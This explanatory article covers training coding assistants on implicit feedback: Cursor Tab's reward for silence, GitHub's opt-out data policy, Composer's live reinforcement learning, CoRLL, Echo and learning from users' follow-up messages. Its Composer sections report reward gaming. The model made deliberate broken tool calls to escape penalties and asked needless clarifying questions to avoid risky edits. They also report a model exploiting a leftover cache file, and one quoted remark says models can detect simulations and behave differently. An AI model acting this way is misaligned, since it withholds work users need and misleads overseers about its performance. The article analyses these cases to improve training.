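The exception was the version of the coding tool, since programmers accepted more suggestions in older versions. The company attributes this to programming libraries changing while the model's training data stayed the same, which made its suggestions increasingly out of date.

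Jiang and colleagues also conclude that programmers will wait for better code, because programmers whose suggestions took longer on average accepted more of them. This evidence is weak, since the time an individual suggestion took made no significant difference to whether it was accepted, and programmers in Copilot Arena accepted fewer suggestions when they had to wait.

The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion before it appeared. The network was right 97.3% of the time, but the reported error rates imply that programmers rejected about 90% of the suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92.2% of the time. The filter the company was using was right 38.4% of the time on that set, below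 the 50% expected from random guessing.

Used as a filter, the new network would have hidden about 90% of all suggestions, including 14% of those that programmers accepted. That loss is about the same as in two of JetBrains's filter tests, but the network would have interrupted programmers far less often. The result may not carry over to other companies. The researchers split the data by date, so the network could have learned the habits of the people it was later tested on. Its most important input was the tool's version number, which may partly identify a team or a period.

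Habit strongly affects how often programmers accept suggestions, which is a problem for a company that trains on acceptances. If one programmer accepts half of all suggestions and another accepts a tenth, they can give opposite feedback on the same line of code.

### A reward for staying silent

Cursor Tab predicts the programmer's next edit, which may be elsewhere in the project, and in 2025 it ran more than 400 million times a day. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the Tab model already had a rich internal representation of the code, so Cursor preferred to train that model to avoid bad suggestions rather than add a separate filter. The model would also learn to suggest nothing when it could not predict what the programmer would do next.

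SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, in a deal that valued Cursor at $60 billion, according to the Chinese news report *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026). Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, the model gets a reward of

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
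- −0.25 if the programmer doesn't accept it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

At *p* = 0.4, this is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so the model does better by showing the suggestion than by staying silent, which earns 0. At *p* = 0.1, it is 0.075 − 0.225 = −0.15, so staying silent is better. The break-even point is 25%, because one acceptance makes up for exactly three rejections.

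A company can set how likely acceptance must be before the model shows a suggestion. With a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance, −*t* for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing, a suggestion with acceptance probability *p* has an average reward of *p* − *t*. Setting *t* = 0.5 would therefore train the model to show a suggestion only when acceptance was more likely than not. Without a penalty for rejections, showing a suggestion would never be worse than showing nothing, so training would not teach the model to withhold any.

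With the simple version of the reward, a model could score higher by sticking to trivial suggestions. If a programmer accepted a missing bracket 90% of the time and a useful ten-line function 50% of the time, the average reward would be 0.65 for the bracket and 0.25 for the function. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code, but the post doesn't give the formula.

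### From Tab presses to new weights

The reward scores what the model did, but training needs to know how to change the model's weights. Cursor uses a policy gradient, a method that estimates this from the model's own behaviour and the rewards that followed. In its standard form,

gradient of the average reward = average of *R* × ∇ log π(*y*)

Here *y* is what the model did for one request, either a particular suggestion or silence. π(*y*) is the probability the model gave to *y*, and *R* is the reward. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights so that a quantity rises fastest. For each logged request, the company computes the adjustment that would make the model more likely to do the same again and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results. A positive reward makes the behaviour more likely, while a negative one reverses the adjustment and makes it less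 likely.

Suppose a situation comes up 1,000 times, and the model makes the same suggestion 500 times and stays silent the rest. If programmers accept the suggestion 10% of the time, the 50 acceptances add 37.5 points and the 450 rejections subtract 112.5. The total is −75, so training makes the suggestion rarer. At an acceptance rate of 40%, the 200 acceptances add 150 points and the 300 rejections subtract 75, for a total of +75. Silence adds nothing to either total, so it becomes more common at the 10% rate only because the suggestion becomes rarer.

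The method therefore needs the model to behave somewhat randomly. If the model made the 40% suggestion only 10 times in 1,000, the total would be 1.5 points instead of 75, and training would be slow to correct it for making too few suggestions. If it never made the suggestion, there would be no feedback to learn from. JetBrains has the same difficulty with its filters.

Randomness doesn't remove the need for on-policy data, because the formula averages over what the *current* model does, and every update changes the model. The old logs may contain no reactions to what the new version usually suggests. A developer can reweight old records to correct the proportions, but this can't supply reactions to suggestions that no programmer saw.

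Cursor released each new version to users and collected fresh reactions to it. In 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and gather the data for the next step. If Cursor ran this process continuously, it could make 12 to 16 updates a day, each based on roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Anthropic, which also relied on fresh comparisons, updated its early assistant's policy about once a week.

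The reward can only reflect reactions that arrive before the model's next update. A Tab press arrives within seconds, but if the programmer discovers the next day that the accepted code mishandles an empty list, the model may already have been updated a dozen times. Cursor's later work on larger coding tasks uses a slower signal, which is whether users keep the edits.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

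The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two gives the change in accepted suggestions for the same number of requests:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

The number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same. Cursor doesn't publish its accept rate, but suppose the old model's was 30%. For every 100 suggestions it made, programmers would have accepted 30 and rejected 70. The new model would have made 79, with about 30 accepted and 49 rejected. Under the simplified reward, the total would have more than doubled, from 5 points to about 10.5, almost entirely because there were about 21 fewer rejections.

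This is a good result if the comparison was fair. Cursor seems to have removed many unwanted suggestions without reducing the number programmers accepted. JetBrains's filters also raised the accept rate, but the share of code written by completion probably fell.

The calculation doesn't show that programmers got as much useful code as before, because the accepted suggestions may have changed in length and programmers may have later deleted more or fewer of them. Jackson and colleagues also don't say whether they compared the two models on randomly assigned users over the same period, and they give no margin of error. Since the training rewarded acceptances and penalised rejections, a higher accept rate mainly confirms that the training worked as intended.

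A measure the training did not target would be more convincing. De Moor and colleagues point out that the accept rate is closely related to how productive programmers *feel*. They cite a trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken about 20% longer. That trial used tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date, but people can misjudge their speed with better tools too.

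Separate filters still have advantages over Cursor's approach, although De Moor and colleagues consider that approach promising because it might remove the need for a trigger model. A trigger model can avoid unnecessary runs of the large model, whereas Cursor Tab has to run even when it shows no suggestion. Jiang and colleagues favour a small filter because a company can adapt it to each programmer and retrain it often without changing the large model. Cursor has shown that the suggestion model itself can be retrained frequently, at least by a company with hundreds of millions of requests a day.

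GitHub has also used reinforcement learning for the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. GitHub had to change its terms before it could train on what its customers do.

### GitHub's data policy of April 2026

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on data from people with individual Copilot plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless they opt out. By November, this default also covered the Max plan, according to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*.

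GitHub may collect everything the user sends to Copilot, the suggestions they accept or edit, their thumbs ratings, the code around the cursor, the comments and documentation they write, and their use of features such as chat. It may share the data with companies in its corporate family, including its owner Microsoft, but not with outside AI companies for training their own models.

GitHub's AI model training policy exempts Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers and any repository (a project's stored code and its history) that an enterprise owns. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that students and teachers are also exempt. People who had already refused to let GitHub use their data for product improvement stay opted out.

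GitHub doesn't train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning stored code. But when a programmer uses Copilot in a private project, Copilot has to read some of the code to make a suggestion, and GitHub may train on what Copilot reads. For someone who keeps Copilot on all day, the exemption may protect little of the code they are actively working on.

GitHub says it wants the new data because real use makes better training data than the public code and hand-written samples it started with. It had trained on data from Microsoft employees for the past year, and reports "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". It also expects the new data to lead to more secure code and help catch bugs.

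The first claim is plausible, but GitHub gives no figures, and JetBrains's tests show that a higher accept rate can come with less accepted code. A higher accept rate is also no evidence for the second claim, because a programmer who accepts a line with a security hole usually doesn't know that it has one.

### Consent by default

Many programmers objected to having to opt out. Sawers (2026), in *GitHub to use Copilot interaction data for training by default*, quotes one who asked, "Who in their right mind will opt into sharing their code for training?" The commenter called the default a dark pattern, a design that steers people into something they wouldn't choose.

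If the commenter is right that hardly anyone would volunteer, GitHub has a practical reason for its default, since an opt-in scheme would produce little data, all of it from unusually willing people. But that reluctance would also undermine the idea that users agree to the default, because someone who never opens the settings page hasn't expressed a view.

Other companies have handled consent differently. For InstructGPT, OpenAI left out prompts where informed consent was hard to get. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans to improve its models if the user allows it, with exceptions such as conversations flagged for safety review. It leaves out incognito chats.

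Consent is harder with implicit feedback than with votes. Someone who presses thumbs-down knows they are sending the company feedback and can choose not to. A programmer presses Tab to write code, and can avoid sharing that reaction only through the setting or by giving up the feature.

Another commenter asked what legal basis GitHub had in the European Union, where consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) names the development of AI as a "legitimate interest", a basis in European data protection law that is separate from consent and applies only when the user's rights don't outweigh the company's interest. The consent standard therefore doesn't apply to GitHub's policy, but it is still open whether an interest in better suggestions outweighs a programmer's interest in keeping code private.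 European and British users can object to the processing, and users can ask GitHub to delete their personal data.

When a user opts out, GitHub promises to stop collecting their data but does not promise to undo training that has already happened. The default therefore matters more, because a programmer who hears about the policy in the autumn may already have contributed months of work.

Some open-source programmers complained more broadly that AI companies ignored the conditions their licences set on reusing their code. A group of them had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over this in 2022. One of Sawers's readers commented that all their software was now on a private server and that they would publish no more of it. If many others did the same, GitHub would lose some of the public code that its models first learned from, even as it gained records of how people react to code.

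The programmer who can opt out may also lack the right to decide how the code is used, since it often belongs to an employer, a client or a university. One colleague on a personal plan can expose it. Washington State University has responded with its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, which bars staff from using a personal Copilot plan on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

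## Edits that users keep: Cursor Composer

After training its Tab model on accepted and rejected suggestions, Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, a coding agent that carries out whole tasks. If a programmer asks Composer to add a discount code to an online shop, for example, it reads files, searches the project, edits code in several places and runs tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes each attempt as a series of actions, each containing one or more tool calls, which are requests such as opening a file or running a command. A difficult task can take hundreds of tool calls.

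### No single key to press

Users can press Tab to accept a single suggestion, but no single key press can rate a whole agent session. Users can accept an agent's edits, but often before they know whether the code works. Acceptance also depends on who is using the agent. In a study of its users, Cursor found that each standard deviation of extra experience raised the acceptance rate for agents' edits by about 6% of the average rate.

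Cursor therefore looks at what happens afterwards. Heule and Katz describe two measures in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and information. One measure is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals. If the agent adds 100 lines and the user has removed 15 by the next check, the Keep Rate is 85%. It falls when users fix the agent's work by hand or ask the agent to fix it.

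For the other measure, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied. A request for the next feature suggests that the work succeeded, while a pasted error report suggests that it failed.

Whether a user keeps an edit is more informative than a click because the user has had time to run the code. But people also delete good code when their plans change and keep bad code they haven't read. Like GitHub's check on accepted Copilot suggestions, the Keep Rate doesn't measure how much a changed line matters.

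Heule and Katz use these measures to compare versions of the harness, and Cursor has reported similar ones for Composer. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that training uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" with an output. He declined to describe the reward for Composer's main training, and Cursor hasn't published a formula for the live reward.

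### A new version every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in March 2026, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, how Cursor trains Composer on live use:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users and records how they respond.
2. It collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
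4. It runs the new version on fixed tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in a day, and the data stays almost entirely on-policy. On-policy data matters because users' reactions are noisy even when they concern the current model, so Cursor needs large batches to see any progress. Old data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

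The fixed tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from sessions by Cursor's own engineers. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the task descriptions are much shorter and vaguer. These differences make CursorBench a more realistic check on a new version, though Cursor's engineers are hardly typical Cursor users. Like any fixed test, it can also catch only the kinds of failure that its tasks and scores cover.

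### Real users and simulated ones

Most of Composer's reinforcement learning happens in simulated coding sessions. A simulation can reproduce a computer quite faithfully because the files, commands and error messages can all be real. It is much harder to simulate the person who wrote a vague request and will decide what to do with the result. Another language model can play the user, as in the work of Williams and colleagues, but the agent then learns to get good responses from that model, even where its responses differ from those of real people. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real sessions removes this source of error.

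Another reason to want realism, Cassano says, is that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and then behave differently than they do with users.

However, simulation has a big advantage because the model can attempt the same task many times. Suppose it succeeds at an easy task in 90% of attempts and at a hard one in 10%, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Composer 2's training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. A success then counts for 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on the easy task and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 on the hard one, so the least expected successes affect training the most.

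A real user's request normally produces only one attempt, so unless Cursor estimates difficulty in some other way, successfully renaming a variable looks the same as successfully finding an obscure bug. This is one reason live training needs so much data.

Live training can't produce a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one. Cursor first teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulation, then improves it with live feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, called the live stage "the cherry on top". He also pointed out that a failed experiment wastes only some computing time in simulation but spoils a person's work when it is run on a user.

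### Small gains in the A/B test

Cursor reported these changes from A/B testing of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Cursor doesn't disclose how many users took part, how long the test ran or how uncertain the results are. It also doesn't give the starting rates or say how long an edit had to remain to count as kept. If the changes are relative and 10% of requests had drawn a dissatisfied reply, the new rate would be 9.69%, or about three fewer such replies per 1,000 requests. That gain is worthwhile for a company with many users, though few of them would notice it.

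As with the Tab model's accept rate, these gains may mainly show that the model learned to get more reward. Some of the improvement in satisfaction may come from shorter waits.

The persistence rate can rise while users keep fewer edits in total, for example if the agent attempts only easy edits. An accept rate can rise in the same way when a filter hides suggestions. Cursor does not report how many edits the test included, and Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits.

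### Broken tool calls that left no record

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, for example by using the wrong format. This meant that a failed attempt received no bad reward if it contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The model could learn to make broken calls on hard tasks even if training never rewards one. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model faces 100 hard tasks. It makes valid calls on 90 of them, of which 18 succeed and 72 fail. The total is −54, or −0.6 per valid attempt, so training makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely. The 10 attempts with broken calls contribute nothing because Cursor discards them. They become more common only because valid attempts become rarer, as silence did in the Tab example.

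Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If each broken call now earns −1, it scores worse than a valid attempt at −0.6, so training favors the valid attempt. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the problem in this example can arise without intention if the missing data coincide with the model's failures.

Cursor doesn't say how it discovered this problem. Its harness team tracks tool errors for each model and tool, and gets an alert when the rate rises well above normal. A check like this could have revealed the problem.

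### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It could lose reward for an edit the user disliked but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky.

Users often want the agent to ask a clarifying question. If someone asks for a discount code feature without saying whether the discount applies to delivery charges, the agent should ask. But the reward also favoured questions when the agent had no good reason to ask. Cursor attributes this to an unspecified quirk in the reward function and says the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction.

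A simple reward with the same flaw would give +1 for an edit the user keeps, −2 for one the user rejects and 0 for a question. An edit with a 60% chance of being kept then has an average reward of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so asking a question is better. If the user's answer raises the chance to 90%, the average becomes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the agent should make the edit. But if the request was already clear and the task is just difficult, the answer doesn't raise the chance. The edit still averages −0.2 and another question still earns a reward of 0, so the agent can keep asking indefinitely.

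One fix would be to penalise each unnecessary question by 0.3, which would make attempting the difficult edit better than asking again. Cursor says only that it noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function until the behaviour stabilised.

The Tab model's reward also gave 0 for doing nothing, which worked well because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who asks an agent to do a job still needs it done, so the agent's reward has to account for work the agent avoids.

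### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack therefore helps developers find a problem to fix.

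This is convincing where users can check the work. If the shop's checkout page crashes, the programmer will probably paste the error into the next message or remove the code. The agent can't avoid that negative feedback by exploiting a weak automated test, because the programmer needs the page to work.

The clarifying questions are a less encouraging example. Every affected user could see that the agent had asked a question instead of editing, but Cursor says it caught the problem through monitoring, not complaints. A single needless question looks normal, and the pattern shows up only across many sessions. The same kind of monitoring works in simulation, without users. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments and using only the terminal, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer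 2.5* (May 2026) describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and worked out the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Monitoring tools caught this too.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward accurately measures what users want. This is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the measure is inaccurate.

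The argument is weakest for faults that users can't see. Suppose the discount feature works but exposes customers' addresses to anyone who edits the web link. The programmer keeps the code and moves on to the next task, so the code counts as a success on both of Cursor's measures. Users of GPT-4o similarly rewarded answers that were bad for them, and Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded bookings that didn't exist.

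Larger changes make such faults easier to miss. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of Cursor's effect on software projects, warns that reviewing an agent's changes across many files is very different from reviewing a few suggested lines, and that programmers may rely on the agent too much and review less carefully. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, says verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in AI-powered software development. If users tend to keep code they don't understand, a reward for kept edits could even favour code that is hard to review. Security scans and independent tests would help because they don't depend on the user noticing faults.

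### Learning from the edit itself

The Keep Rate reduces a user's edits to a number, but the edited text also shows what the user wanted instead. It is hard to decide how far to trust that text. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) assume only that an edit improves the text on average, so they use each edit as a preference pair rather than as a text to imitate.

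They describe the quality of an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. If *R* is the value of a text to the user, an edit has quality α when

*R*(edit) − *R*(draft) ≥ α × (*R*(best) − *R*(draft))

If a draft is worth 0.4, the edited version 0.5 and the best possible text 0.9, the user has improved the draft by 0.1 out of a possible 0.5, so α can be at most 0.2. The developer doesn't need to know α or any of these values.

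The researchers then prove a limit on how far the model's drafts fall short of the best possible ones:

average shortfall ≤ (average ranking loss + average noise) / α

The proof depends on the model always showing the draft it ranks highest. If the user can improve that draft, the model must have ranked the two versions wrongly, and its loss is the size of the improvement. When α is 0.2 and there is no noise, the draft falls short of the best possible text by at most five times that loss. So as the model learns to rank edits above drafts, its drafts approach the best possible text, even if no user ever writes it. The guarantee still holds when edits are weak, but the bound is looser.

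No model can rank every possible text, so the practical algorithm, CoRLL, approximates this. It samples one or more drafts, shows the user the one it ranks highest, and stores that draft with the user's edited version. After collecting a batch of pairs, typically 64, it updates the policy with one step of DPO and continues with the new policy. Because the user writes the better answer, the model doesn't have to generate it by chance, as it does in ordinary paired choices, where it writes both candidates.

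Tucker and colleagues tested CoRLL on a 7-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter assistant. Paying people to edit thousands of texts would have cost too much, so an expert model wrote the improved versions. For the main test, it wrote up to five candidates and supplied one that was only slightly better than the draft. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

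| Feedback | Summaries | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better version | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| The same, with some wrong pairs | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Choice between two of the model's own drafts | 56.0% | 54.4% |

Rewriting only the last five tokens of each summary was enough to improve the model. The method also worked well despite errors in the data. Late in training, more than 35% of the summary pairs and 45% of the assistant pairs had the worse text marked as preferred.

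These results probably overstate how well training on real edits would work. The expert model had already trained on each task's preference data, so its rewrites passed on knowledge that the model learning from them lacked. The wrong pairs were also only mildly wrong, because they arose when the expert couldn't improve on a good draft and supplied its best attempt anyway. A real user might replace a correct fact with a false one, and many users might make the same mistake.

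### Echo: the final code as the right answer

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, May 2026) used real programmers and made the stronger assumption that the code a programmer ends up with is the answer the model should have given. The researchers tested their system in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use each day.

When CodeBuddy is asked for a completion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two sections as the programmer types, accepts suggestions or edits them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo records the code now between the two sections as the final version.

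That version may contain twenty lines when a useful suggestion would have been one line. A larger language model cuts it down to the next logical unit, such as a single line or function call. Another check removes code with errors, passwords or personal information, and examples where it's unclear whether the assistant should have suggested anything. Some of the remaining examples are empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, about one empty example for every ten others worked best, because a higher proportion made the model suggest code too rarely.

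Dong and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to make the model more likely to produce the final code. This loss does not use the rejected suggestion, whereas CoRLL would have paired it with the final code. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-Coder on 50,000 examples. The product averages 273 requests per user per day and receives 50,000 requests in under half an hour of average traffic.

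| | Before Echo | After Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, Tencent Cloud | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Share of code written by AI, Tencent Cloud | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Acceptance rate, external users | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Share of code written by AI, external users | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The increase in the share of code written by AI matters because JetBrains's filters had raised the acceptance rate while that share probably fell. At Tencent Cloud, the acceptance rate rose by 39% in relative terms, but the share of code written by AI rose by only 9%. The new model probably made fewer or shorter suggestions, which would fit its training on trimmed and empty examples.

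The Tencent Cloud figures compare different months over a five-month period in which the researchers kept improving the system, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised test. The gains among external users make it unlikely that the model had only learned one company's habits. But the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from users correcting the model. Echo collects the final code even if the programmer ignored every suggestion, so 50,000 examples of ordinary recent code might have helped nearly as much.

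Echo can also reinforce mistakes that nobody notices, because if a programmer accepts a faulty line, the next round of training treats the model's own error as the right answer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick hack, and say future versions will need a better way to judge its quality. CoRLL's weaker assumption is safer for code that a user improved but didn't perfect, though CoRLL learns nothing from suggestions that the user left unchanged.

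### Longer tasks, fewer verdicts

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but more meaningful, because users would judge a finished feature instead of a single edit. Cassano said that Cursor was still trying to shorten its update cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it as tasks grew.

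Feedback on a long task is also harder to learn from. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and the user likes the result, a single reward reinforces both the useful calls and the mistakes. Dong and colleagues expect a similar problem with projects that last days or weeks, where it may be unclear which of the agent's proposals led to the final code.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct individual mistakes in simulated training. For example, if the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the task, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to give similar probabilities without the hint. The rest of the session keeps its ordinary reward.

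In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor credits this method, harder tasks and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, but doesn't mention live feedback, so it is unclear how much the five-hour loop contributed. Cursor has since merged its model work with that of SpaceX's AI division. According to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026), Grok 4.5 was the first model they trained together. In August, Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of the combined effort.

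## The user's next message as feedback

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user types "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", the model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The user gave no rating, but the complaint is more useful than a thumbs-down because it identifies the instruction that the model ignored. Cursor counts dissatisfied follow-ups to compare versions of its coding agent, and other researchers train models on the follow-up messages.

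Most of this work uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their logs. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the users' messages. In 26.5% of them, the user tried the same request again with some kind of feedback, and after the fifth turn the share was 83%. Only 1.25% of all the messages contained praise. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used narrower criteria and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only about 13% of conversations with more than one turn. Part of the gap is probably because Jin and colleagues also counted users who simply added detail to a request.

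### Writing the answer the user wanted

Shi and colleagues turn a complaint into a paired choice in four steps:

1. GPT-4o compares each user message with nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision.
2. It summarises what the user wanted, which here is a one-word answer.
3. A model receives this summary as a standing instruction and answers the original request again, ideally with just "YES".
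4. The new answer and the one that drew the complaint form a pair, with the new one preferred, and DPO trains on it.

Dissatisfaction is harder to detect in a user's message than satisfaction. Agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators had a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The user never sees the new answer, so nobody knows whether it would have satisfied them. In a sample of 500 pairs, a GPT-4o judge rated just over 70% of the new answers written by GPT-4o as fitting the user's stated preference better than the old ones. The figure for smaller models was only about 50%. The researchers discarded the smaller models' failures but kept all of GPT-4o's pairs.

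The full dataset has 20,281 pairs. Training on the GPT-4o version raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. Most of that gain probably came from GPT-4o's writing. Training instead on 20,000 ordinary prompts, with GPT-4o writing two answers to each and picking the better one, raised Phi 3's score to 32.5%. For another model, Qwen 2, the ordinary prompts worked slightly better than the users' conversations, 40.6% to 39.4%.

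In a fairer test, each model writes its own answers, without the stronger writer. The conversations still beat the ordinary prompts for all three models tested, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Users' complaints seem to help, but much less than the headline gains suggest.

### Rewriting answers and using the user's history

Jin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. In the first of its two versions, the model rewrites its answer in response to the user's complaint, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. The training prompt also includes a persona, a short description of the user's tastes that a language model writes from earlier conversations.

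The second version works even when a request has no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them with the persona in its input. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. If a user has often asked for shorter answers, the reward model may score "YES" above a full sentence before the user complains.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both ways and compared it with versions trained without the follow-ups or without the persona. For the middle column, OpenAI's o3 model estimated how the particular user would judge answers to held-out conversations.

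| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites made with the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

The first version gained 19.5 points on users' own conversations, 5.7 of them from reading the follow-up. Reading the follow-up made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2, where the questions aren't tied to particular users, as one would expect if follow-ups mainly reveal what particular people want. Ten human participants also preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons, though this doesn't isolate the effect of the follow-ups.

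Some complaints in the data may describe faults that the answers they follow don't have. To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. For example, Llama might have answered "YES", and the record would still contain the user's complaint, "I said YES or NO only."

This mismatch may be one reason filtering mattered so much. The researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, training on rewrites raised scores by only about 3 points on either kind of test. Jin and colleagues blame the small gain on noise in users' messages, such as low-quality prompts, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts what the user asked for earlier.

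### A signal for every token

Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on the model's ability to correct itself when given a complaint, and use neither a reward model nor a rewritten answer. Their method adds the user's follow-up to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in its old answer, given the expanded request.

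With *x* for the conversation up to the answer and *o* for the follow-up, the signal for each token is

signal = log p(token | *x*, *o*) − log p(token | *x*)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer. A positive signal means the model would have been more likely to write the token if it had known about the complaint, and a negative signal means it would have been less likely to. The invented probabilities below show how this works for the question about water.

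| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the model continued instead of stopping, so training makes the comma less likely after "YES". Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, something else has to become more likely, and the obvious candidate is the marker that ends the answer. A thumbs-down would have penalised the whole answer, including "YES".

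The formula follows from a simple aim, which is to make the model answer as it would have if it had already seen the complaint. Write *p* for the ordinary probabilities of the next token and *h* for the probabilities with the complaint in view. Training tries to reduce the KL divergence between them:

KL = sum over all tokens of *p*(token) × (log *p*(token) − log *h*(token))

Training treats *h* as fixed and adjusts only *p*, which appears twice. The changes that come from the *p* inside the logarithm cancel out, because the probabilities must still total 1. What remains, with the sign reversed because training wants the divergence to fall, is

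average of (log *h*(token) − log *p*(token)) × ∇ log *p*(token)

over tokens that the model itself would write. This is the policy gradient that Cursor uses for its Tab model, with the signal in place of the reward *R*. A Tab press gives one reward for a whole suggestion, while here each token gets its own. Researchers call the method self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

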